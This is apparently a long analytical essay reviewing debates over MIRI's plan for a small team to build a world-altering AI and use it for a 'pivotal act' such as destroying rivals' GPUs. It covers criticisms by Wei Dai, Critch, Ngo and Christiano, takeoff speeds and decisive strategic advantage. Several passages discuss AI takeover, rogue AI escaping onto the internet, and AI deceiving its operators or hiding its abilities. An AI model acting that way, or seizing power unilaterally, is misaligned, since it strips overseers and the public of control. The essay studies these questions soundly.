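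MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) grants much of this and gives examples. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also factor very large numbers, which mathematicians assume to be too hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the whole system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was sound, but it did not cover that attack. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure a computer's power use or the radiation it gives off, which most security proofs ignore.

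The proof can also be wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a type of digital signature with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later another group showed that anyone could easily break it despite the proof, which contained an error nobody had noticed.

Computers can help with errors like Boldyreva's. Yudkowsky argued in 2005 that if a formal system is consistent, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. But no proof checker can determine whether a theorem covers everything that could go wrong, which was the problem with Rabin's system. Dai thought that proofs of an algorithm's correctness fail less often than proofs of security because an algorithm is easier to test and it is easier to say exactly what it should do. He thought Friendliness would be even harder to test and specify than security. *Evaluating the feasibility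 of SI’s plan* adds that any real system involves compromises and mistakes in its implementation, so a proof about the design would not cover the system as built.

MIRI concluded that no AGI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, and that friendliness is probably harder to define than security because defining it takes a good deal of philosophy. It also concluded that a design would certainly fail without a proof and might work with one. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't help a team judge when it knows enough to launch. A team as strict as Yudkowsky sounded in 2013 would probably have become one of Dai's cautious teams, which never launch.

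### Whether anyone could have checked the work

One researcher, who by Dai's account had spent years working towards a task AGI, defended the plan in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. The researcher would probably want a team to go ahead, even with something as drastic as destroying all the GPUs, if it had a real solution, had checked everything three or four times, and had worked out how to govern the result by a sane and moral process. The researcher considered the world's distrust and the concentration of power serious worries, but did not think they were always decisive. The researcher also thought the comparison with cryptography proved too much, because experts can build systems that are probably secure, at least against known kinds of attack, even though many amateurs wrongly believe that their own encryption is secure.

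Dai replied that a small team aiming for speed and secrecy can't check its work well enough. Cryptographers can trust a system because thousands of other experts, who gain prestige by finding flaws, have had years to attack it in public. Dai would have been more comfortable with MIRI's plan if thousands of world-class researchers had examined the design over years or decades. He suggested an open process like the one NIST, the American standards agency, uses to choose encryption algorithms. MIRI's plan left no time for such a review and depended on keeping the design secret.

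Yudkowsky's 2017 requirements support Dai. Under them, an adequate project would give its staff only the information they needed, which would have kept many of them from seeing the whole design. A closed project could still appoint internal critics, but it would have to choose them from people it had already vetted for agreement on the main points.

Philosophical mistakes would have been especially hard to catch. Dai recalled Yudkowsky saying that he would not "flinch from" trying to solve all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI by himself. Dai had asked him at the time how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. The researcher read the exchange and was largely unconvinced, seeing overconfidence about finding solutions but no sign that Yudkowsky would have mistaken a bad solution for a good one. But people who make that mistake don't know they have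 made it, so outside review matters. A commenter on *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane* made the related point that someone who is perfectly rational 99 per cent of the time but has occasional fits of rage may be more dangerous than a slightly less rational colleague who is stable.

Dai also asked whether anyone had ever written down the sane and moral process for governing the result. He doubted that there was a suitable task for a task AGI. If it destroyed every GPU, he wrote, everyone would start building new ones the next day. The researcher's own position was that nobody should build AGI at all, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right for a team with a sound solution to get there first. Dai said he would have been more tempted to excuse MIRI if, while pursuing its plans, it had said that nobody should build AGI. He couldn't remember it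 saying so before its change of course in 2023.

Dai's argument is stronger, at least about the plan as MIRI wrote it. The researcher describes a team that has had plenty of time and has survived comprehensive scrutiny. A team with a two-year lead and a policy of secrecy could not have had that much time or scrutiny.

### What Dai had argued before

Dai can partly document his claim that he saw the failure coming. He quotes a 2004 message in which he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to enhance human intelligence. His post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) goes further. It argues that people of present-day intelligence have a low chance of being able to build a Friendly AI, even with unlimited money, and a high risk of building an unfriendly one by accident, or helping others to do so.

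A reply defending that post lists further drawbacks of making the attempt. People are competitive, so one team's effort gives others a reason to start. Unless a team's security is nearly perfect, its ideas and code will leak to developers who care less about safety. It is also hard to campaign against AI while trying to build it.

These writings show that people worried about hidden errors and about encouraging rivals well before MIRI's research failed. Dai admits the phrase "illegible safety problems" is new, but says the general idea was available or should have been obvious. There is less evidence that his arguments about power and consent are as old, since they appear in neither the 2011 post nor the 2004 passage. Dai may have held those views at the time, but the old texts he relies on are about competence and competition, not legitimacy.

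### Raising human intelligence first

In the 2011 post, Dai proposed an alternative: delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection. He hoped for many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and also mentioned drugs, brain surgery and copying human minds into computers. Dai doesn't claim the idea as his own. The writer Vernor Vinge had discussed human enhancement in 1993 as one of several routes to superintelligence, and Carl Shulman wrote about repeated embryo selection in 2009.

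Dai argued that people below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seem at best just clever enough to build an unfriendly one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required the same minimum intelligence. He also supposed that the risk of an accident rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent, because it takes some intelligence to build anything dangerous and more to avoid the mistakes. If people today are near the point of greatest risk, greater intelligence would make them safer. Even if enhancement went badly, the enhanced people would probably still leave a future that reflected human values to some degree.

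Commenters questioned the threshold. One argued that knowledge accumulates, so people no cleverer than the inventors of the windmill could eventually build a space shuttle. Dai's argument therefore needs a time limit, and its defenders in the discussion proposed about a century. Another commenter asked for evidence that having von Neumann's ability would make Friendly AI much easier to build relative to unfriendly AI. A third pointed out that motivating such people to reduce the risk is itself an alignment problem.

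Yudkowsky had already published an argument against waiting for enhanced people, which Dai quoted under his own post. Yudkowsky noted that engineers built the 747 without first learning how to enlarge a bird, and argued that AI might similarly be easier than enhancing a brain, in which case waiting could be fatal. If AI was much harder, working on it in the meantime would do no harm. He concluded that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a small range of cases.

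Dai's side replied that working on Friendly AI can do harm if it is much harder than both enhancing people and building an unfriendly AI. The attempt then takes money and people away from enhancement and makes it more likely that an unfriendly AI comes first. They also argued that a careful team starts behind, because a Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as an unfriendly one. The difficulty of enhancing people isn't tied to the difficulty of AI in this way, so enhancement at least has a chance of arriving first.

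The idea had some support at the time. Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing for enhancement first and told Dai that most of its about two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai suspects that the idea faded because Yudkowsky was so keen on building Friendly AI directly, but he has no direct evidence. Another participant remembered people wrongly assuming that MIRI was already working on enhancement.

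Steven Byrnes expected that having more geniuses would speed up both dangerous and safe AI, but in 2025 he looked for reasons he might be wrong. One is close to Dai's curve. Perhaps some people are clever enough to build dangerous AI but not clever enough to see why they shouldn't, and enhancement would make others clever enough to see it. Byrnes saw no sign of this in the people he knew of, among whom intelligence and good judgement about AI seemed roughly unrelated. Another possibility is that enhanced people might make better decisions as executives and politicians, but he thought there would be too few of them, and that millions of people are already cleverer than those in charge. Parents might also select embryos for personality as well as intelligence. Byrnes had some sympathy with that idea but noted that the science does not yet exist. In December 2025 he added that even if it did,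 parents would have no particular reason to choose the kind of child who would reduce the risk from AI.

His argument is strong against enhancement alone. But Dai proposed enhancement together with a delay, and if the delay held, the new geniuses could not speed up dangerous AI as today's have. Dai's proposal would then depend mostly on the delay. A child conceived in 2011 would turn 30 in about 2042, so governments or somebody else would have had to hold AI back for three decades, which would have taken far more cooperation than MIRI's plan did.

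Byrnes also denied that Dai's objections counted against MIRI in particular. He argued that any project that built superintelligence, including a large international one, would use contested philosophy, miss hidden problems, put a few people within reach of enormous power, and impose a risk that most of the world didn't want. He added that if the project paused to get everyone's consent, someone else would build the AI first. Byrnes is right that these faults are widespread, but some projects would have them worse than others. An open project with thousands of reviewers would find more problems than a secret one with twenty staff, even if it missed some. If the faults are bad enough in every available project, that is a reason to build nothing for now, which is what Dai wanted. The actual disagreement between the two men is about whether anyone could have arranged such a halt.

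### Whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself

In the first version of his post, Dai wrote that MIRI wanted its Friendly AI to "take over the world" so as to lower the risks to humanity's survival. Oliver Habryka objected that, in roughly ten years of spending time with MIRI's researchers, he had understood the plan to be to make progress on alignment, create a field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He knew less about the years of confidential research and couldn't rule out that MIRI had also meant to build something itself, but thought this fairly unlikely.

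For MIRI's early years, the evidence favours Dai. The institute's stated mission in 2000 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up his reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the AI. Outsiders discussed the idea in similar terms. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) describes Friendly AI as an offensive approach to computer security, summarised as "take over the world".

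By 2013 MIRI's position was less clear. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had agreed on a compromise for the institute's bylaws, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice, and build a superintelligence only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary but wanted to keep the option. At the October meeting with Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem. A few minutes later he said that the AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", but that it would come from a project that showed far more concern for safety than anyone in AI then did. He had little hope of handing results to an ordinary AGI project at the last minute. So another group might build it, but only one that had worked in MIRI's way from the start.

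Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, remembers the later period as ambiguous too. People at MIRI discussed possible pivotal acts and thought they would need an aligned task AGI to perform one. When she raised weaker forms of nanotechnology, they were not persuaded. In her view, MIRI was at least advising others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over the world. Its secrecy made it hard to know how much it expected to do itself.

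Habryka advises whoever is going to build very powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible, to use it to prevent hostile superintelligences. He sees an "enormous gulf" between giving this advice and trying to take over the world. He also objected to treating every pivotal act as a takeover, since he counts MIRI's current campaign for an international ban on AI as a pivotal act.

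The distinction matters a good deal for judging MIRI's conduct but less for judging the strategy, because whoever followed the advice would still have faced Dai's launch dilemma and held the same power without most people's consent.

After talking to Habryka and Taylor, Dai changed his wording to a plan "to build a world-altering Friendly AI". He remarked that something everyone on the forum had known twelve years earlier now took effort to document. He guesses that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to help build a world-altering AI and had the most influence there.

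## The view that planning to act alone was politically naive

Wei Dai's objections mostly concern what a small team would do with a finished design. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks the damage starts years earlier, as soon as a group decides that it will one day stop everyone else by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), he argued that such a plan harms the group that holds it, frightens its rivals and ignores the help available from outside. He had heard the case for acting alone from dozens of people around effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements from which much of the AI safety field grew. Some were joking, but at least a dozen turned out to be serious when he pressed them.

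### The step Critch rejects

Critch reconstructs their case in three steps.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to develop the means of destroying other groups' hardware.

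He accepts the first step. He also accepts the second, but would reword it to "if the world lets other projects continue", because the first group is not the only one that could stop them. He rejects the third because a company on its way to AGI will probably build other surprising things first, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted that such things were possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to stop the other projects alone and by force at the last minute.

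Critch is right that the third step doesn't follow from the other two. Even if somebody has to stop the other projects, it needn't be the first developer. But most people who favoured a pivotal act understood this and thought nobody else would do it. One commenter, who shared Critch's dislike of aggressive unilateral action, wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that telling a worried developer to leave the matter to the United Nations doesn't help if the developer can't make the United Nations care.

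### What the intention does before anyone acts

A project that plans to shut down its rivals needs staff who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with them. He also expects them to distrust one another. An "us against the world" feeling is hard to keep up as a team grows and people leave for other employers, and a recruit with conventional opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence.

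Competitors will also hear about the plan, if only from staff who change jobs. They will then have more reason to race and take risks, since the winner intends to impose its own theory of safety on everyone. They may also fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch later added that a chief executive would find it unnerving to employ people who are willing to violate other companies' property rights for the greater good, since one of them might leave with the AI and use it against the company.

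These are predictions, and Critch names no project that suffered in this way. But Yudkowsky's 2017 requirements lend them some support, since an organisation that screens all its members and is prepared to erase its own disks expects betrayal by insiders.

One commenter doubted the point about racing, since AI companies had plenty of other reasons to race. That is a fair answer about commercial rivalry, but a weaker one to the point about fear, because ordinary competitors don't expect one another to destroy their equipment.

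### Emergency powers without a lone enforcer

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible state builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build these tools. Having an AGI carry out, or even design, an attack on other people's property adds further danger because the AGI may be deceiving its operators.

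In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch proposes an alternative. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there is no weak pivotal act, and takes this as a reason not to rely on one actor for the whole change. He wants a "pivotal process" to achieve the same outcome, with many states and companies each contributing a part. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes far more secure and devices around the world can shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One institution that imposed all this would be performing a pivotal act. But if different bodies designed the devices, built them and installed them in their own jurisdictions, the world would change piece by piece, and nobody would have to recruit staff who think like villains. Critch argues that this is safer and more practical to attempt, but does not predict that it would succeed.

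Yudkowsky replied by asking how the world dictatorship running the system would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until it was less vague. A commenter with a background in hardware and software security objected that nobody has said what behaviour identifies a rogue AI, and that any detector with a margin of error will miss some real cases or shut down harmless machines. The commenter added that using an American system against a suspected AI in Russia or China may amount to an attack on that country.

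Spreading the work over many institutions solves part of the problem. A government can agree to have such devices on its own territory, and its agreement removes much of what makes a pivotal act alarming. Governments that refuse would have to be either coerced or exempted, and the next AGI project would go to an exempt country. Another commenter on Critch's first post suggested narrowing the problem with a contract. Developers would promise in advance to stop their own work if whoever built the first AGI asked them to, and the first developer would promise to treat them well. Force would then be needed only against the few who refused to sign.

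Some readers disliked the second post for a different reason. One thought a pivotal act was probably necessary and worried that Critch was making the subject disreputable, so that people would rush into such an act at the last minute without thinking it through. The commenter also distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, adding partners and procedures to the most careful AGI project could make it safer but let a careless one overtake it. To avoid this, Critch's process would have to begin well before anyone has AGI, which is when he wants it to begin.

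### The gain-of-function reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged the forecast about governments by comparing AI with gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. By 2022 scientists had plainly demonstrated that this could be done, and there were plenty of ideas for regulating it, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth asked how a demonstration of frightening AI would do more to bring about a ban. He thought gain-of-function research should be much easier to ban than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no enormous industry depends on creating one. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and called the rest of his argument a fairy tale about a brighter world than this one.

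Others questioned the comparison. One commenter said that gain-of-function research threatens individuals more than it threatens governments, whereas an AI that could plainly overthrow a government would give every state a reason to protect itself. Another vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity specialists had not made a ban a priority because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. If so, there was no ban in 2022 partly because people had not tried hard to get one.

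Demonstrations such as self-driving cars and the solution of protein folding had not persuaded governments to stop AI. A commenter argued that a demonstration strong enough to persuade them would have to threaten something transformative, and might start an arms race instead.

Critch answered that Wentworth was analysing the act as if it came out of nowhere, when a project can't prepare for such an act without causing fear and panic in other laboratories. Wentworth accepted that intending to act alone would cause problems. But he replied that the important question was whether aiming to act alone gave humanity a better chance than aiming for joint action, and that Critch had not compared the two. He believed that aiming to act alone made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for everyone else's reactions.

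Wentworth gave no calculation for that figure. To win the argument, he would have to show that one project could build AGI, align it and carry out the act despite the hostility its plan provokes. Critch would have to show that joint action has a comparable chance of success, or that planning to act alone does enough harm to offset its better odds. Critch listed the harms but did not estimate them. He also wrote that there were many viable options for regulating AI, but he named none in the post, and a commenter asked for three.

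The harm from planning to act alone matters more to people who are more hopeful about humanity's survival. If humanity has a 2 per cent chance of survival when nobody plans to act alone, the plan can lower that chance by at most two points, so it is worth trying even if it has only a 5 per cent chance of working. If humanity's chance is instead 60 per cent, many of the plan's successes would come in cases where humanity would have survived anyway. Assuming the plan's chance of working is independent of whether humanity would survive without it, the plan does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of survival by more than about two points in the cases where it fails. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can therefore accept nearly everything Critch says about distrust and racing and still favour the plan.

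Critch conceded to Yudkowsky that he might take the pessimistic side of their bet if he were looking at the universe from outside, but he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. About a year later Wentworth, one of the pessimists, conceded that he should lose some credit as a forecaster because governments had come marginally closer to stopping work on more capable AI, although he still expected no ban.

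His example has since changed as well. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes an early stage of the dispute in 2012, when US officials asked a virologist to read drafts of two papers about altering a lethal bird flu virus so that it might spread among people, work the US government had funded. President Trump ordered an end to dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, but the White House missed its deadline for the new policy. By September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported, critics of the research feared that meaningful restrictions would never come.

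They came in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, called it the first explicit prohibition. The policy has large gaps. Research that only might turn out to be dangerous can go ahead after an independent review, and according to a footnote, stopping all such work in the United States, including privately funded work, would take new legislation. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biology either, and only sets up a group to monitor it.

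One government has partly met Yudkowsky's challenge, but only for research that it funds. The ban came more than fourteen years after the bird flu drafts, and only after a pandemic that some American politicians blame on a laboratory leak. A project with a two-year lead could not wait that long. Still, the ban counts against the idea that governments never act on such dangers, and it supports Critch's advice to begin early.

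### The day after

Another commenter on Critch's first post asked what a successful team should do after melting the world's GPUs. In the commenter's view, every government would see the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on, with more hostility than before. The team would therefore need an AI that could defeat every army on Earth. To keep society from collapsing, the team would probably also have to become the government or take control of the existing ones. The commenter thought an AI that could do all this safely would be little easier to build than a complete Friendly AI, which a limited AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

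A defender replied that melting the GPUs once would not count as a pivotal act, because something has to stop people from making new ones. Without claiming that either was realistic, the defender gave two examples of how an AGI might do this. It might change people's minds through propaganda, which need not anger any government, or it might leave behind machines that destroy GPUs indefinitely and do almost nothing else. The first commenter thought that persuasion on that scale was another way of ruling the world, and that people would get around the machines' definition of a GPU. Elsewhere, a critic of the idea pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study how the machines identify GPUs and design chips that escape detection.

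Yudkowsky called the example unrealistic and said he could see easier acts, since releasing nanomachines all over the Earth is a huge alignment problem. In his view, an act would count only if it also blocked new systems with more than one networked GPU. He added that a project able to do this safely could probably direct its machines against other targets too, or credibly threaten to, which implies that the AI would supply its own military defence.

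Even with alignment solved, he could not see a realistic way to get that far in anything like the present world, unless perhaps Demis Hassabis of DeepMind made an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He called this a further "sociological problem" that looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it. His questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger states would be tempted to seize the AI and the people who ran it, and Singapore would be under enormous pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Someone else answered that Singapore would be a less tempting target if its ally could find and melt any object it chose.

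The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Both describe a project that can overpower every state and must remain able to, assuming, as Paul Christiano did not, that one project could get that far ahead. A task AGI would keep one of its advantages over a sovereign, because an AI that guards its operators against the world's armies still doesn't need a theory of the good life. But guarding them is not a bounded task, because the AI has to keep doing it against intelligent opponents who adapt, for as long as the ban on other projects lasts. Its makers also couldn't keep it weak for the sake of safety.

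A less ambitious act could avoid some of this. In a separate discussion, one participant argued that even a ten-year setback to chip production would be worth a great deal if AGI was otherwise six months to two years away, because it would multiply the time left for alignment by five to twenty. But chip production would recover, and by then better algorithms might let people build AGI on old hardware. The team would also still have to face the governments it had attacked, though it might not need to rule them.

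A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argued that unlimited technical ability would remove the need for political ability, and vice versa, but that realistic plans need some of both, and more of one when they have less of the other. Critch liked this framing. When MIRI gave up the sovereign for a less capable AI, its plan therefore came to need more political support, but MIRI did not specify in its 2017 strategy where that support would come from.

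### How the plan looks from outside

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, extended the criticism to the whole AI safety field in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the field "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and try to keep research and models from being released. He thought they did this more than most advocacy groups, partly because they judge actions by their consequences and feel that nobody else will act in time.

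Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they judge a proposal by how it would change the balance of power, and they resist proposals that would concentrate it. Ngo's examples include public criticism of companies that withhold their models and the growth of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He expected resistance to grow as more people came to see control over AI as worth fighting for, since some of them would be extremely good at winning such fights. He advised the field to inform the public, to support checks on concentrated power, and to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. He also warned against believing that it is your job to ensure a good outcome, because you then start to see other people as obstacles to control. MIRI's 2017 strategy, which worked backwards from a good outcome to a project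 strong enough to secure it, is a fair example of that belief.

Several readers thought it strange to hear this from an employee of OpenAI, a company that was seeking far more power than its critics were. Ngo answered that the public already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. Others thought his label was too broad because it seemed to cover someone who attends a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy. Ngo replied that he meant a pattern of behaviour, and that one event doesn't make a pattern, just as one grain of sand doesn't make a heap.

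Some of MIRI's defenders repeated that advising a government or a company to use AI against dangerous projects gives the adviser no power. Ngo thought this made little difference to how the world reacts, because people who gather power for good reasons can't prove their reasons are good. But he remarked that MIRI had sought a kind of power too strange to provoke much resistance, beyond a suspicion that it was a cult. The resistance he describes therefore can't explain why MIRI's plan failed. It would have come later, when the plan was close to working and governments had begun to believe in it.

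Ngo's remedies have problems too. One reviewer judged that Ngo had badly underestimated political polarisation in the United States. Campaigners need public attention to get laws passed, but an issue that gets attention there tends to divide the parties, however cooperative the campaigners are. Another critic thought some power-seeking was unavoidable, and wanted anyone who gained power to accept limits on its use as they gained it. The critic distrusted any plan that requires trusting that the right group will still be in charge later and will know what to do.

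Turning to governments doesn't remove the difficulty. Ngo considers most proposals for AI safety regulation, including the policies MIRI has campaigned for since it changed course, structurally power-seeking because they give people from the field a say over which models others may release. But voters in a democracy can at least remove a government that regulates badly, while MIRI's earlier plan gave outsiders no such power over the operators.

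## The view that AI was never going to come from one small project

Andrew Critch and Richard Ngo objected to planning for overwhelming power, while Paul Christiano doubted that a small project would ever come near it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano rejected the plan's assumption that one team would go quickly from a system of little practical importance to one that could overpower every state. He expected AI to come from a large industry whose products would improve step by step and change the world a good deal before any of them could take it over.

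### The argument from continuous progress

The dispute is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky forecast a fast, local takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction that an AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. Hanson answered that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

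According to Kaj Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, Yudkowsky granted that nobody is likely to pull far ahead of the world while progress takes thousands or millions of engineers. If a project makes only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent rise in its own productivity speeds it up by 0.5 per cent. He expected a local takeoff anyway because he thought an AI would eventually do the outside engineers' work itself.

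Christiano expects AI to take over work gradually and in many places. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would bring. Whoever then built the better one would have to deal with rivals who owned its predecessors.

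Christiano proposed a test for this, which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 per cent a year. Christiano predicted that output would double within some four-year period, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled within a single year. So his "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

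In the 2022 post, Christiano applied the same reasoning to the scenarios that Yudkowsky usually described. He wrote that by the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will already have either transformed human research or killed everyone in some more boring way. He didn't expect an AI to hide its abilities until then, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and that training selects against systems that hold back. He thought AIs would do AI research much as people do and get better at it gradually, so he didn't see an AI's ability to improve itself as a special threshold.

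Christiano expected AIs to help with research in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He agreed that this doesn't make the alignment problem go away, since AIs may fail at it as people have. But the careful project in Yudkowsky's argument has to solve alignment at roughly human speed before its lead runs out, while in Christiano's scenario AIs speed up alignment research as they bring the deadline closer.

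AI research and alignment research may not speed up equally. A reviewer of the post pointed out that it may be much easier to specify a goal for AI research, such as a higher score on a test, than for alignment research. If so, developers would find it easier to train AIs to make AI more powerful than to make it safe.

### Why no single act need be pivotal

If many developers have AIs of similar strength, aligned systems can reduce the danger without anyone having to stop every other developer at once. Christiano wrote that they can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He uses "free energy" to mean opportunities that nobody has yet taken. An AI that escaped into today's world might find a great deal of profitable work to do and many weaknesses to exploit.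 It would find fewer if aligned AIs of similar ability were already running the factories, writing the software and managing the armies.

Each of these uses may help only a little. But ten measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would together remove about 65 per cent of the original risk, and none of them would look like a pivotal act. Christiano thought the search for a single decisive act had given people unrealistic ideas about the future and about what AI companies should do.

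The idea of using up free energy is the most doubtful of the three, because it assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful good AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attacking may be easier than defending and people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that a government might refuse to let even a supposedly aligned AI secure its nuclear weapons, while a rogue AI would break into them without permission. The commenter added that people might never agree to release friendly nanomachines across every border, harming wildlife, even if that were the only defence against hostile ones.

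Byrnes concluded that the feasible answers were all extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AIs that people could no longer correct. Such answers would bring back something very like a pivotal act. If he is right, better research and public demonstrations would still be worth having, but mainly as preparation for a larger step.

### The political argument

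Christiano also objected that in many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts, a laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage but uses it only for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so Christiano thought existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is. Critch had made a related point two months earlier, that merely intending to carry out such a plan does harm. Christiano conceded that restricting powerful computers through ordinary political influence would require an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky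 gave human survival by any route.

The two probabilities are not quite comparable, because humanity could restrict computers and still fail to solve alignment later. But a pivotal act that destroys or restricts computers leaves the same work to do. Such an act also requires the laboratory to build and align an extremely powerful AI first, which Yudkowsky himself expected to go fatally wrong. Preferring that route requires being almost certain that governments will not act. Christiano allowed that someone who knew much more than he did about the details of government might be justified in being that confident, but he saw no sign that Yudkowsky was.

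### What Christiano grants

Christiano listed 19 points of agreement before he began to disagree. The ones that bear most on the single-project strategy are these:

- Powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup.
- Catastrophically dangerous systems could exist soon, and people may not agree about the danger until the systems are already here.
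- AI will probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable, and there is a real chance that it will take months.
- Developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and they can probably sell valuable products without having solved it, so the market won't force them to.
- No existing plan for alignment is especially likely to work without a lot of revision.
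- Getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI is a difficult problem of international politics. In 2019 Christiano gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, and the response to Covid-19 lowered his confidence.

In the comments, Christiano put the chance of losing control of the future to AI at around 20 per cent. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that the last stage could be quick and deadly, and disagreed mainly about the years before it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often went from saying that developers have only one critical try to saying that they can't learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He accepted the first claim but rejected the second, and people can run many experiments in a world full of slightly weaker AIs.

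### Whether a gradual takeoff could still produce a winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project might still win. He began with Christiano's slogan that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the rest of the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

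Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that some project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in Christiano's world.

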